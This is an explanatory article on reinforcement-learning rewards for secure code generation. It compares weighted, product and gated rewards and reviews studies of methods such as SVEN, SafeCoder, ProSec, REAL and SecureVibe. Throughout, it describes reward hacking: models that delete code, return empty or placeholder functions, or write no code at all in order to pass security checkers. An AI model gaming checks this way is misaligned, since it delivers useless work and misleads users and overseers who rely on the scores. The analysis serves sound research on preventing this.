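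Treatment also made some secure programs vulnerable, on average 4.1% of those on BigCodeBench and 6.9% of those on SecCodePLT+. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder originally wrote a secure function that copies a spreadsheet to a new location and reads it. With CodeGuard+, the model put both file names directly into a shell command, which lets an attacker inject other commands through a file name. The worst case was PromSec on DeepSeek-Coder, where about 10 of the 41 secure, working programs on SecCodePLT+ still worked but became vulnerable.

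### Kinds of broken output

A BigCodeBench task asks for a function that creates a given number of text files in a given directory, writes a random digit in each, and moves the cursor back to the start of each file. DeepSeek-Coder's solution passed all the unit tests. It also built its file paths directly from the directory name it received, which Dai and colleagues classify as path traversal. With CodeGuard+, the same model produced two import lines, a comment about creating the directory, and this:

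```python
def task_func(directory, n_files):
    return n_files
```

Dai and colleagues say that only the imports and the function declaration remain, but their published listing also includes the comment and the final `return`. Like the empty `read_note`, the function is safe only because it touches no files. But it returns the number of files requested, so a programmer who checked only that value would think it had worked.

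Deletion was also easier than adding a guard in this task. The guard in `read_note` works because the developer knows which folder is allowed. Here the caller chooses the directory and the task doesn't specify a permitted folder, so the model would have had to invent a restriction to enforce.

To find out how common such cases were, Dai and colleagues inspected every BigCodeBench program from DeepSeek-Coder that had gone from working but vulnerable to secure but broken. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

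| What went wrong | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code removed | 52 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 21 (68%) | 58 (92%) |
| Junk output | 6 (9%) | 0 | 2 (6%) | 0 |
| Code unrelated to the task | 0 | 0 | 4 (13%) | 5 (8%) |
| Still vulnerable, but the analysers missed it | 2 (3%) | 5 (25%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| Other | 9 (13%) | 3 (15%) | 3 (10%) | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |

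Junk output means text such as the word "task" repeated many times. "Other" covers programs that lacked a necessary import or were incomplete in some other way. Across the four methods, removal accounts for 143 of the 183 cases, or 78%. PromSec has the highest share, as might be expected of a method that keeps revising until an analyser reports no problems. Eight of the programs were both broken and vulnerable, but the security score recorded them as improvements.

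These percentages cover one model on one dataset, and SafeCoder's are based on 20 programs. They also exclude the larger group of losses, the 438 cases across the four methods in which the same model, on the same dataset, went from a secure, working program to a secure, broken one. Dai and colleagues did not sort those cases by cause, but the removal of vulnerable code can't fully explain them, because the analysers had found none in the original programs.

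### How much "secure" code fails to run

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found similarly high failure rates when it tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on a different benchmark, CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with unit tests. The paper summarises the result as 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs not functioning, but in its results these are percentages of all expected outputs, including any that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable and any that the model failed to produce.

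The share among outputs that CodeQL accepted must be somewhat higher, and the published figures are enough to put limits on it. With SVEN, CodeQL accepted 66.3% of the expected outputs and flagged 13.1%, while 46.0% did not function. Even if every flagged program was also broken, the accepted programs must include the remaining 32.9 points of broken code, which is half of them. If none of the flagged programs was broken, the share is 69%. The same calculation for all three methods gives:

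| Method | Accepted by CodeQL | Not functional | Not functional, among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 50% to 69% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 44% to 57% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 59% to 61% |

Under each method, roughly half or more of the code that earned a good security score did not work. The comparison includes no untreated models, so it is hard to tell how much of this the methods caused. SVEN, for example, ran on CodeGen, an old family of small models that fail many tasks anyway. Tessa and colleagues also report joint rates for security and correctness, but these are higher than the share of programs that passed the unit tests, even though a program was supposed to pass them to be counted. The shares of non-working code don't depend on that calculation.

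### ProSec and SafeCoder on security-sensitive tasks

In 2026, Wu and colleagues retested SafeCoder, along with ProSec, a newer method based on preference training, on two security benchmarks. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so they used Gemini-2.5-Flash to grade how well each program met the requirements, from 0 to 5, and rescaled the grades. CWEval has unit tests, and its functionality score is the share of those tests that a program passes. "Safety" is the share of programs that pass the benchmark's own security check.

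| Model | Training | CyberSecEval safety | CyberSecEval functionality | CWEval safety | CWEval functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | none | 64.45% | 36.29% | 23.53% | 42.49% |
| | ProSec | 77.00% | 13.91% | 15.96% | 27.39% |
| | SafeCoder | 79.06% | 25.85% | 21.01% | 35.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none | 62.38% | 45.59% | 32.77% | 59.12% |
| | ProSec | 71.65% | 22.65% | 14.56% | 24.42% |
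| | SafeCoder | 70.24% | 35.59% | 18.64% | 39.73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none | 61.53% | 54.33% | 33.61% | 60.17% |
| | ProSec | 69.25% | 25.66% | 27.35% | 48.63% |
| | SafeCoder | 67.93% | 39.38% | 19.49% | 41.31% |

On CyberSecEval, both methods made all three models safer but less functional. ProSec raised CodeLlama's safety by 12.6 points but cut its functionality score by more than 60%. Dividing the Effective Safety Rate by the safety rate gives the average functionality of the secure programs alone. ProSec lowered CodeLlama's Effective Safety Rate from 20.96% to 9.64%, so the average functionality of its secure programs fell from 33% to 13%.

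On CWEval, safety fell as well, in all six cases. CWEval's security tests run the program, so a program that crashes may fail them for that reason alone, whereas a checker that only reads the code doesn't penalize crashes. That would explain why the two benchmarks give different results on whether these models became more secure. Averaged over both benchmarks, the Effective Safety Rate fell by 14% to 54% of its original value.

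The papers that introduced the two methods had reported that models remained useful. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su et al., 2025) measured a drop in CodeLlama-7B's vulnerable code from 52.0% to 26.0% on tasks from CyberSecEval. Over the same training, the model's average pass@1 rose from 24.9% to 29.0% on a multilingual version of HumanEval, a general programming benchmark, and from 34.5% to 39.9% on MXEval, another such benchmark. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) reported that SafeCoder brought models to about 90% secure code, some 30 points more than without it. The paper called this "security-for-free" because it found little loss on HumanEval and other general benchmarks.

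Most of this is compatible with the later measurements. Wu and colleagues also found that ProSec raised safety on CyberSecEval and left CodeLlama's pass@1 on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, unchanged at 25.98%. The damage was to the functionality of programs written for security-sensitive tasks, which neither group of developers had reported on.

ProSec also lowered scores on general benchmarks. On HumanEval+, pass@1 fell from 75.00% to 68.84% for the smaller Qwen model and from 79.88% to 59.51% for the larger one. CodeLlama's scores dropped only at larger k, with pass@10 falling from 57.32% to 34.76% on HumanEval+ and from 67.20% to 47.88% on MBPP+. When pass@1 holds steady and pass@10 falls, the model succeeds about as often as before but on fewer different tasks. Its ten attempts at a problem have become more alike, so if the first one fails, the others probably will too.

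On HumanEval+, SafeCoder raised CodeLlama's pass@1 to 34.88% but lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, from 75.00% to 54.33% and from 79.88% to 62.07%. He and colleagues had not tested Qwen models, so these drops limit their claim more than they contradict it.

Wu and colleagues made these measurements to show that their competing method, SecCoderX, avoids the problem, and it has the best average Effective Safety Rate on all three models. The ProSec results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B deserve the least weight, because no trained version was available and Wu and colleagues trained one on data that ProSec's developers had generated for CodeLlama. A language model graded functionality on CyberSecEval, although a check of 50 programs by hand agreed with it in most cases. However, functionality fell in all six cases on CWEval, which measures it with unit tests instead of a judge. Dai and colleagues,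 who were not promoting a method of their own, also found that SafeCoder broke most of CodeLlama's good programs on BigCodeBench.

ProSec's training data may explain the damage. Xu and colleagues had the model write vulnerable programs and then asked it to fix them. If a static analyser reported no vulnerabilities in a fix, the fix became the preferred answer in a training pair. The model sometimes left out parts of the program it had not changed, so they filtered out such answers by looking for phrases like "remain unchanged" and setting a minimum length. They also discarded code with syntax errors. None of these checks runs the program, so a fix could pass them all and become a preferred answer even if it did not work.

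To protect the model's general ability, Xu and colleagues added pairs in which the ordinary answer to an ordinary programming request was preferred and a security-hardened program was rejected, so that the model would not add security code where it didn't belong. When they used 70% of these pairs, 25.6% of the model's code was vulnerable and it scored 45.1% on general programming. When they used 10%, vulnerable code fell to 5.9%, the lowest figure in any of their experiments, and the general programming score fell to 15.3%.

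## Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight

The simplest way to train a model on both rewards is to add them together. The trainer chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each program the weighted-sum reward

r = α·s + (1 − α)·p

where s is 1 if the security checker reports no vulnerability and 0 if it reports one, and p is the share of unit tests the program passes. With α at 0 the model trains on the tests alone, and with α at 1 it trains on security alone.

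At any weight in between, a program that passes everything gets the maximum of 1, so the guarded version of `read_note` always ranks first. The weight affects only the order of the flawed programs. That order matters because a model that rarely writes a perfect program learns mostly from comparisons between flawed ones.

### How the weight ranks flawed programs

The table below gives the reward for each version of `read_note` at three weights. The strict version rejects every slash and every second dot.

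| Program | Tests passed | Security checker | α = 0.25 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 3 of 3 | clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open | 3 of 3 | flagged | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 1 of 3 | clean | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Empty | 0 of 3 | clean | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Botched | 0 of 3 | flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The empty program, which does nothing, earns α, and the open program, which works fully but is insecure, earns 1 − α. They tie at α = 0.5, and the empty program scores better at any higher weight.

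A secure program that passes a share p of the tests earns α + (1 − α)p. This is more than the open program's 1 − α when

p > (1 − 2α) / (1 − α)

At α = 0.25, a secure program has to pass more than two thirds of its tests to earn a higher reward than a vulnerable program that passes them all. At α = 0.4 the threshold is one third, which is why the strict version ties with the open one in the table. At α = 0.5 the threshold is zero, so passing a single test is enough.

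A security fix can raise the total reward even if it breaks some tests. Fixing a flagged program adds α to its reward, and breaking tests subtracts (1 − α) times the share of tests broken, so the total rises as long as the fix breaks less than α/(1 − α) of the tests. That limit is one third of the tests at α = 0.25 and two thirds at α = 0.4. To avoid rewarding fixes that break more than a tenth of the tests, a trainer would need to set α to about 0.09. But at that weight, removing the vulnerability from a program that passes every test raises its reward only from 0.91 to 1.

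The sum has a clear benefit over either reward alone, because each reward alone reinforces one flawed program as strongly as the guarded one. With α at 0.5, a GRPO group of the guarded, open, empty and botched programs gets rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so only the guarded program becomes more likely.

This works only if the group contains a program that is both secure and functionally correct. In the earlier group of eight failing programs, where only the empty one was clean, α scales the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels out. The empty program gets an advantage of about +2.6 whether α is 0.01 or 0.99. PPO does not divide by each group's standard deviation, so with PPO a low α does reduce the push towards the empty program.

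### When an easy reward beats a hard one

The tie at α = 0.5 assumes that the open program always passes its tests. Real attempts often fail. Suppose a model can either return an empty string, which earns α every time, or attempt a real but vulnerable solution, which passes all the tests with probability ρ and none of them otherwise. The attempt earns (1 − α)ρ on average, so the empty program pays better whenever

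ρ < α / (1 − α)

At α = 0.25, the empty program gets a higher reward if fewer than a third of the attempts work. At α = 0.4, it does if fewer than two thirds work, and at α = 0.5, it does unless every attempt works.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for equal weights. Its model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward that is easier to get. The policy can choose an action that always earns the auxiliary reward, an action that aims for the primary reward and sometimes misses, or an action that earns nothing. Each of the first two actions has the same chance, η, of earning both rewards. If η and the success rate ρ are both below 1, a policy that follows GRPO's average update ends up always choosing the auxiliary action, regardless of where it starts.

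In one of their simulations, with ρ at 0.9, the policy starts out choosing the primary action 45% of the time and the auxiliary action 5% of the time. GRPO first makes the primary action more common, but the auxiliary action later becomes dominant. A trainer who stopped early would conclude from the training curve that adding the rewards was working.

Li and colleagues also saw this happen in trained language models. Models rewarded for fast programs learned to write programs that exit immediately and solve nothing. In a test that rewarded short answers to maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.0% of the problems within four attempts when trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, and 58.1% when it received the brevity bonus only for correct answers.

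None of their auxiliary rewards measured security, however. In the proof, both useful actions also have the same chance of earning the two rewards together, so the policy can't improve by learning a better way to earn both. A code model can, if it learns to write the guarded program. An attempt that is always secure earns α plus its test reward, so it never earns less than the empty program. Whether a model trained on the sum drifts towards deletion therefore depends on whether it finds secure solutions that work before it settles on secure ones that don't.

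### REAL: a static analyser plus unit tests

REAL is the most thorough test of the weighted sum for security. Yao and colleagues built it after training a model on the security reward alone, using prompts from the dataset behind CyberSecEval. That model learned to write empty code or only comments, which the checker gave the highest score.

REAL adds unit tests and trains with PPO. The paper describes the two rewards as "averaged", which would make α 0.5, but its list of training settings gives no value for α. A program that fails to run, for instance because of a syntax error or a crash, gets −1 instead of the sum.

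This penalty doesn't apply to an empty program such as `return ""`, which runs without error and still earns α, but a serious attempt now risks losing a point. If α is 0.5 and a model's programs are perfect whenever they run but crash more than a quarter of the time, the model would earn more on average by returning an empty string. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, since REAL's coefficient is only 0.001. An empty program that had become 500 times as likely as in the original model would lose about 0.006 points.

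The security checker is a static analyser that Yao and colleagues wrote themselves after finding CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on one of their datasets. It rewrites each program so that every variable receives a value only once, which makes values easier to trace to their origin. It then looks for unguarded paths from source to sink. They designed it to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible, even if that meant some false alarms. It covers 18 types of weakness, including path traversal and SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command.

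They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two security datasets. SafeSQL contains database tasks, 339 for training and 85 for testing. SecCodePLT+ covers a wider range of weaknesses and has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. (It is a different extension of SecCodePLT from the one that Dai and colleagues made under the same name.)

To see what each reward contributed, Yao and colleagues also trained models on each one separately. These runs are the two ends of the scale, α = 0 and α = 1. The results for the 7B model on SafeSQL are:

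| Training reward | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Functional only (α = 0) | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Security only (α = 1) | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Adding the security reward barely reduced functional correctness. The model trained on both rewards solved 73 of 85 tasks, and the model trained on tests alone solved 74. The difference was also one task at the two smaller model sizes.

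The second row is the most surprising. The untrained model usually wrote secure queries, and training on unit tests almost eliminated them, even though secure and vulnerable queries earn the same reward. Random drift is an unlikely explanation, because the secure share fell below 9% at all three sizes. Pasting the user's text directly into the query was probably a more reliable way to pass these tests, so the model learned to do that. Leaving security out of the reward can therefore make a model's code much less secure than it was before training.

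Training on security alone did not lead to empty programs on SafeSQL, and the number of tasks the 7B model solved fell only from 55 to 54. The usual fix for SQL injection may explain this. Passing the user's text through placeholders takes a small change to one line and leaves the rest of the query intact, so deleting the query is hardly any easier.

SecCodePLT+ has more varied weaknesses, and training on security alone reduced functional correctness more there, at least for the smaller models. The functional pass rate of the 0.5B model fell from 12.8% to 7.3%, and that of the 3B model from 28.0% to 15.9%, while the 7B model improved slightly from 29.9% to 34.2%. The checker accepted 92.7% of the 0.5B model's programs, but only about one in thirteen of those worked. The effect was stronger in a related experiment, where the checker looked for problems such as missing type annotations instead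 of vulnerabilities. Trained on that reward alone, the 0.5B model got 99.8% of its programs past the checker, but its functional pass rate fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

These are the joint pass rates for all the models, along with those of models that Yao and colleagues fine-tuned on the datasets' secure reference solutions:

| Training | SafeSQL 0.5B | SafeSQL 3B | SafeSQL 7B | SecCodePLT+ 0.5B | SecCodePLT+ 3B | SecCodePLT+ 7B |
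|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 27.1% | 58.8% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Functional reward only | 2.4% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 20.7% | 28.7% |
| Security reward only | 35.3% | 55.3% | 63.5% | 7.3% | 12.2% | 28.7% |
| Both rewards | 69.4% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 39.6% | 60.4% | 61.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.3% | 68.2% | 72.9% | 45.7% | 45.7% | 46.3% |

Both rewards together beat either one alone in every column, usually by a wide margin. The smallest model did not collapse into writing empty programs on SecCodePLT+, even though the calculation in the previous section would have predicted trouble there. If α was 0.5, an empty program would have received a reward of 0.5, and the untrained model's own programs probably averaged less, since only 36.0% were secure and 12.8% passed all their tests. But programs that scored well on both rewards would have received more than an empty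 one, and the model evidently found such programs.

Adding the security reward lowered the 0.5B model's functional pass rate on SecCodePLT+ from 73.2% to 58.5%, compared with drops of about 3 points for the 3B model and 2 for the 7B model. About half of the 0.5B model's programs that counted as secure did not work.

### Security comes first in training

Yao and colleagues found that the security reward levelled off before the functional one. They illustrate this with programs that the 0.5B model wrote for one SafeSQL task at different points in training. The first program pastes user input into the query and joins two price conditions with AND where the task calls for OR. A later one uses placeholders but still has the wrong condition. Only the last one has the right logic, and it also converts the prices to numbers before using them.

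This order arises because the security reward is easier to get. The model can use the same placeholder technique on every task, whereas the right conditions differ between tasks. Once nearly every program is secure, the security reward is nearly constant and no longer affects which programs become more likely, so the tests determine the rest of the training. The weight therefore matters most early on, when programs still differ in security. If the model learns placeholders during that period, the tests can improve its programs afterwards, but if it learns deletion, few working programs remain for the tests to reward.

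### Where supervised fine-tuning won

On SecCodePLT+, the 0.5B model scored 45.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 39.6% with REAL. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, because reinforcement learning needs a reasonably strong model to start from. The untrained 0.5B model wrote a working, secure program on only 6 of the 164 test tasks, so it had few good examples of its own to reinforce, while fine-tuning supplied one for every training task. The gap between the two methods is ten tasks, small enough that chance could account for it.

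The separate scores also make the larger models' advantage less clear. On SecCodePLT+, fine-tuning gave a higher functional pass rate than REAL at every size, for example 86.6% against 75.6% at 7B. REAL had the higher joint rate because the checker accepted 82.9% of its programs and only 51.2% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model was trained on solutions that were supposed to be secure, so either it did not learn what made them secure or the checker often rejects secure code. The same checker provided REAL's training reward, and Le and colleagues found that much less of the improvement carries over to independent tests.

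That overlap also affects another of REAL's comparisons. Yao and colleagues replaced the static analyser in the reward with the security tests that came with the datasets, and the 7B model's joint pass rate on SecCodePLT+ fell from 61.6% to 31.7%. The static analyser still graded security, which favours the model trained with it. But the functional pass rate, which does not depend on the security checker, also fell, from 75.6% to 63.4%, and it was lower with security tests at every model size and on both datasets. So the static analyser seems to have worked better than the security tests when combined with unit tests in the reward, though by less than the joint rates suggest.

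### Partial credit for code that runs

REAL's functional reward gives credit for each test passed, so it doesn't help a model that passes none. Sijwali ran into this problem with competitive-programming tasks, where a program reads its input and must print exactly the right answer. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote valid Python for 83.4% of these tasks but passed all the tests on only 14.3%. In about 60% of failures the program printed the wrong output, and in about 25% it printed nothing, often because it computed an answer but never printed it.

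SecureCodeRL, the training method that Sijwali proposed in response, gives partial credit for getting part of the way. It uses PPO with a weight of 0.6 on the functional reward and 0.4 on security, so α is 0.4 in the notation used here. The security reward starts at 1 and falls when Bandit finds problems. For a program with no such findings, the rewards are:

| What the program does | Functional reward | Total reward |
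|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses but crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints something but passes no tests | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4·k/T | 0.76 + 0.24·k/T |

Scoring programs that run above programs that crash gives the model something to learn from on tasks it can't yet solve, even when every program in a batch fails.

But partial credit also raises the reward for useless code. At α = 0.4, a secure program needs a functional reward above one third to score higher than a vulnerable program that passes every test. If the functional reward is the share of tests passed, an empty program gets a functional reward of 0 and scores lower than the vulnerable program. Under SecureCodeRL's scale, a program containing only `print(0)` gets a functional reward of 0.6 even if it passes no tests, for a total of 0.76. A fully working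 program gets a total of 0.60 if Bandit's findings reduce its security reward to 0. The working program would score higher than `print(0)` on this scale only if the security weight were below 2/7, or about 0.29.

Sijwali tested the method in a small pilot with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, using 20 prompts for each version of the model:

| Model | Valid Python | Passes at least one test | Clean under Bandit | Mean reward |
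|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| PPO-simple | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| PPO-fresh | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| PPO-continue | 60% | 5% | 100% | 0.41 |

PPO-continue started from PPO-simple and trained further with partial credit. Its 5% result is one program out of twenty, and a program counted if it passed a single test. Because PPO-continue also had more training than PPO-simple, the effect of partial credit is hard to isolate. Sijwali presents the results as a check that the method runs end to end, and lists the comparisons still needed to separate the effects of partial credit and the security reward.

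The pilot can't show a trade-off between security and functional correctness, because every program in the evaluation got the full security reward. A reward that is the same for every program cancels in GRPO, as the functional reward did in the group of eight failing programs. In PPO, the value function learns to predict the extra 0.4, so each program's advantage ends up the same as it would have been without it. If every program also got the full security reward during training, that reward had no effect on what SecureCodeRL's model learned.

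The perfect security scores are also weak evidence that the code is secure. At least 85% of PPO-simple's outputs were not valid Python but still counted as clean. In Sijwali's initial comparison of three larger models, the one with the least valid code (20.2%) had the highest share of clean outputs (99.7%), and the one with the most valid code had the lowest (96.3%). Competitive-programming tasks also leave little room for vulnerabilities, because most of the programs only read numbers and print an answer.

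The mean rewards in the table are odd because partial credit alone should raise the fine-tuned model's mean to at least 0.45 if 45% of its programs are valid Python. The reported mean of 0.40 is only the security reward. The figures make sense if the evaluation counted only the share of tests passed, but then they don't measure the reward used to train the partial-credit model.

### Does the exact weight matter?

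No published study appears to have varied the weight α between a security checker and unit tests while keeping the rest of training the same. Yao and colleagues tested both extremes of α and one value in between. Their results show that a mixture can work, but not how much the proportions matter. The best weight could be far from the one they used, or a wide range of weights could work equally well. Le and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 for every reward they compared.

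Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a sweep of the weights in *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*. They trained a 7B model to write functions for smart contracts, programs that manage money on a blockchain. Their GRPO reward adds three scores of 0 or 1, weighted 0.3 for compiling, 0.5 for having no detected vulnerability and 0.2 for following the required format. With these weights, 53.8% of the outputs on 756 test functions worked and 50.5% both worked and were secure, the highest joint rate among the weightings they tried.

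When Yu and colleagues raised the weight on compiling to 0.5, the share of working outputs rose only to 54.1%, a gain of two functions. But the share of compiling programs with a vulnerability nearly doubled, from 8.6% to 15.7%.

Their reward does not include unit tests, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a weighted sum of tests and security. A contract function with an empty body compiles and contains no vulnerability, so it would get the full reward if its format was right. Earlier training on 7,998 expert-checked solutions presumably kept the model from writing such functions, together with a KL penalty that held it close to what it had learned from them.

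Lowering the weight on the easier reward may not be a reliable safeguard either. When Li and colleagues tried this with their auxiliary rewards, it only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another. The calculations above suggest why. On tasks where every attempt fails, GRPO cancels the weight. On other tasks, the safe weight depends on how often the model's attempts succeed, which varies with the model and the difficulty of the task, so a single weight for a whole dataset will be too high for some tasks.

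The strength of the KL penalty may deserve as much attention as α. Huang and colleagues varied the weights in DeepGuard, which fine-tunes a model by adding up training losses instead of rewards. On the 8-billion-parameter model Seed-Coder, pass@1 clearly depended on the weight of the KL term. Setting it too low could reduce functional correctness, while setting it too high could limit the security gains. The weight on security made less difference within a reasonable range.

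## Rewarding security only when the code keeps working

A weighted sum rewards security even when the program is useless, which is why the empty version of `read_note` gets any reward. A gated reward prevents this by giving security points only to programs that meet a functional condition, such as passing every unit test. Multiplying the two rewards has much the same effect, since the total is zero if either one is zero.

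With s for the security checker's verdict and p for the share of unit tests passed, as before, let f be 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. A trainer can then choose between

- a strict product, r = s·f
- a graded product, r = s·p
- a gated bonus, r = (1 − α)·p + α·s·f

Averaged over many programs, the strict product is the joint pass rate and the graded product is the Effective Safety Rate (ESR), so each reward trains directly for a metric that evaluators already report. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict product to score coding agents, though not to train them. An agent gets a real software project with planted vulnerabilities, and its patch scores 1 only if it blocks the exploits and the project's functionality tests still pass. In the paper's example of a file server with a path-traversal flaw, an agent can't get the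 point by disabling downloads.

### The four programs as one group

The table below shows the guarded, open, empty and botched programs as one GRPO group, with α = 0.5 for the weighted sum and the gated bonus. Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage.

| Program | Weighted sum | Strict product | Gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 1 / +1.41 | 1 / +1.73 | 1 / +1.51 |
| Open | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / −0.58 | 0.5 / +0.30 |
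| Empty | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / −0.58 | 0 / −0.90 |
| Botched | 0 / −1.41 | 0 / −0.58 | 0 / −0.90 |

Adding the security and correctness rewards doesn't change how likely the model is to write the open program or the empty one, while multiplying them makes both less likely. But the product also gives the open program the same reward as the botched one, even though the open program needs only a guard to be perfect. The gated bonus gives the open program a higher reward than the botched one, and it reduces the probability of the empty program more than the product does.

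The drawback of the gated bonus is that the open program gets +0.30, which makes vulnerable code more likely. At α = 0.5, this happens whenever a group contains more programs that fail every test than programs that are both correct and secure, which will be true of most groups early in training. In Yao and colleagues' experiment on database tasks, the effect was large enough that training on unit tests alone nearly eliminated secure queries.

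A different weakness of the graded product is that any security fix raises the reward as long as one test still passes, even if the fix deletes nearly everything else. The strict version of `read_note`, which passes one test in three, earns 0.33, while the open version earns 0. A weighted sum with α at 0.25 stops rewarding fixes that break more than a third of the tests. Generous partial credit would make the product's weakness worse. On Sijwali's scale, a product would give 0.6 to `print(0)` and 0 to the open program.

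Changing how GRPO normalises the rewards is no substitute for a gate. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group, adding the results, and then normalising across the whole batch, because normalising the sum erases some differences between programs. In the group of four, the guarded program would get +1 for each reward and the botched program −1 for each. The open and empty programs would each get one +1 and one −1, so they would still tie at zero. In the earlier group of eight failing programs, the empty one would still get +2.6 from the security reward. But a weight applied after the separate normalisation would no longer cancel, so a small α could reduce that +2.6.

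### Groups with no successful program

All eight failing programs earn 0 under the strict product. The standard deviation is zero, so no program has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. That is better than reinforcing the empty program. But the model also learns nothing from a group of four open and four empty programs, even though the open ones do what the user asked. The gated bonus would give those four an advantage of +1.

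How often this happens depends on the model's success rate and the size of the group. If the model writes a correct and secure program with probability q, a group of G programs contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^G

The weakest model in Yao and colleagues' experiments had a joint pass rate of 3.7% on their wider dataset before training. With eight programs per group, at most 26% of groups would contain a joint success. A functional reward for passing all the tests would do better, since 12.8% of the model's programs passed them and up to 67% of groups would contain at least one that did. The 26% and 67% figures assume that every task is equally hard. In practice, successes cluster on the easier tasks, so fewer groups contain any.

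Sampling 64 programs instead of eight would raise the 26% to 91%, but generation would take eight times as much compute. Extra samples don't help on tasks the model never solves.

The CWE-bench results suggest how this would look for a much stronger model. GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 250 tasks four times. It succeeded every time on 138, sometimes on 44, and never on 68. In GRPO training with these groups of four and the strict product, only the 44 mixed tasks would have changed the model. Getting no signal from the 138 tasks it always solved matters little, but the 68 it never solved are where it has the most left to learn. Eleven agents together made 44 attempts at each task and never solved 20 of them.

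One compromise is to increase the security reward gradually as correctness improves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models in general, recommends multiplying the reward for good behaviour by c·σ(c), where c is the correctness score and σ is the logistic function. A fully correct answer keeps 73% of the behaviour reward, an answer that scores one third keeps 19%, and an answer that scores zero keeps none. One reason the paper gives for choosing this over an all-or-nothing gate is that the reward stays differentiable. That shouldn't matter for GRPO, which doesn't use the reward's derivative, so the practical benefit is the partial credit. The paper also warns that aggressive gating on a very hard task leaves the model with nothing to learn from, as the strict product does here.

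### What published gates have achieved

The simplest published gate checks only that the answer contains code. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a model that learned to avoid vulnerabilities by writing no code. Its trainers then gave the full reward of 1 only to secure answers that contain code, and 0.8 to refusals without code, because the model has to refuse malicious requests. The empty version of `read_note` would still pass this gate, because it contains code. Under this rule alone, refusing also earns a higher average reward than attempting a task unless at least 80% of attempts are secure.

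In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 35B as a coding agent, first by fine-tuning it on examples and then with GRPO, using rewards based on functional and security tests that run the code. A patch earns 1 if it passes both sets of tests, 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests, −0.5 if it fails both, and −0.75 if it cannot be applied to the project. An attempt that produces no patch earns −1. The published list gives no value for a patch that passes only the security tests, as an empty program would.

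They also discard any group in which no attempt earns a positive reward. If a patch that passes only the security tests earns −0.5 like other failures, this removes every group without a working patch, so the model never learns from the least bad of eight failures. But training can still reinforce vulnerable patches that work. With these values, and counting every failure as −0.5, such a patch has a positive advantage when the group has fewer than twice as many fully successful patches as failing ones.

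The table gives results, averaged over three runs, on tasks held out from training. In PatchEval-Gen, the agent must add a feature to an existing project, and in AutoBaxBench it must build a web application's server side from scratch.

| Stage | PatchEval-Gen, functional | PatchEval-Gen, both | AutoBaxBench, functional | AutoBaxBench, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.33% | 13.33% | 33.73% | 18.49% |
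| After fine-tuning | 62.00% | 12.67% | 47.70% | 32.22% |
| After GRPO | 60.67% | 14.00% | 50.95% | 33.89% |

Most of the improvement on AutoBaxBench came from the fine-tuning. GRPO added 1.3 and 1.7 points to the two joint pass rates, about as much as the results varied from run to run. Its gain on AutoBaxBench came from producing more working programs, since the conditional security rate fell from 67.5% to 66.5%. That drop would be expected from a reward that gives vulnerable code half credit, though a change this small could be chance.

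GRPO looks better on a third benchmark, BaxBench. On its 140 tasks that involve types of weakness not found in the training data, the joint pass rate rose from 13.57% after fine-tuning to 17.86% after GRPO, and the functional pass rate rose from 33.57% to 39.29%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker security result on PatchEval-Gen to too few successful training attempts. About 15% of attempts earned the full reward, compared with 30% on AutoBaxBench. They also cite unrestricted file upload (CWE-434), where no training attempt succeeded. But elsewhere they list that weakness as absent from both training datasets, so there may have been no attempts at all. When successes are rare, they recommend a different method, in which the model with hints about the vulnerability acts as a teacher for the same model without hints. This method doesn't need successful attempts, and it reached a joint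 pass rate of 15.33% on PatchEval-Gen.

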